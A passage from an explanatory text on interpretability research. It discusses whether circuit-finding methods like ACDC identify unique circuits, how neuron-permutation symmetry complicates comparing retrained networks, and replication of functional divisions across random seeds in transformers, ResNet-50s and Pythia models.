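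They conclude that ACDC selects from many interchangeable circuits, but they leave open whether the models contain several independent routes. Chen and colleagues don't settle this either, because they tested whether each circuit could work alone but didn't test whether the two work in different ways. Both studies give reason to doubt that the connections found by a single search are the only ones that could support a task.

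### Training the network again

Comparing two trained copies of a network is harder, because the same function can end up in different places. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the six-neuron network, together with all their weights, leaves the outputs the same for every input but moves the four weights of 3 to where the cross weights were. Masks for the strong weights before and after the swap have an IoU of 0. Researchers therefore have to match the neurons first or compare what the parts do.

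Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten of the two-rule transformers, differing only in their random seeds, and seven learned both rules. In six of these seven, removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying and spared the memorised table, while removing the feedforward blocks in those layers did the reverse. But every transformer has separate attention and feedforward blocks, and attention moves information between positions, so this result is only weak evidence that training would reproduce a functional division that the architecture doesn't already suggest.

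The "contact" masks of Lepori and colleagues were confined to the last convolutional stage in two of three ResNet-50s. This suggests that a less obvious division can recur in the same place, though the evidence comes from very few networks.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite earlier work that followed circuits in Pythia models during training and across model sizes. The algorithms stayed stable while the individual components changed. Comparing training stages and model sizes is not the same as retraining a model from new random weights, but the result suggests that a function may recur more reliably than the heads that perform it.
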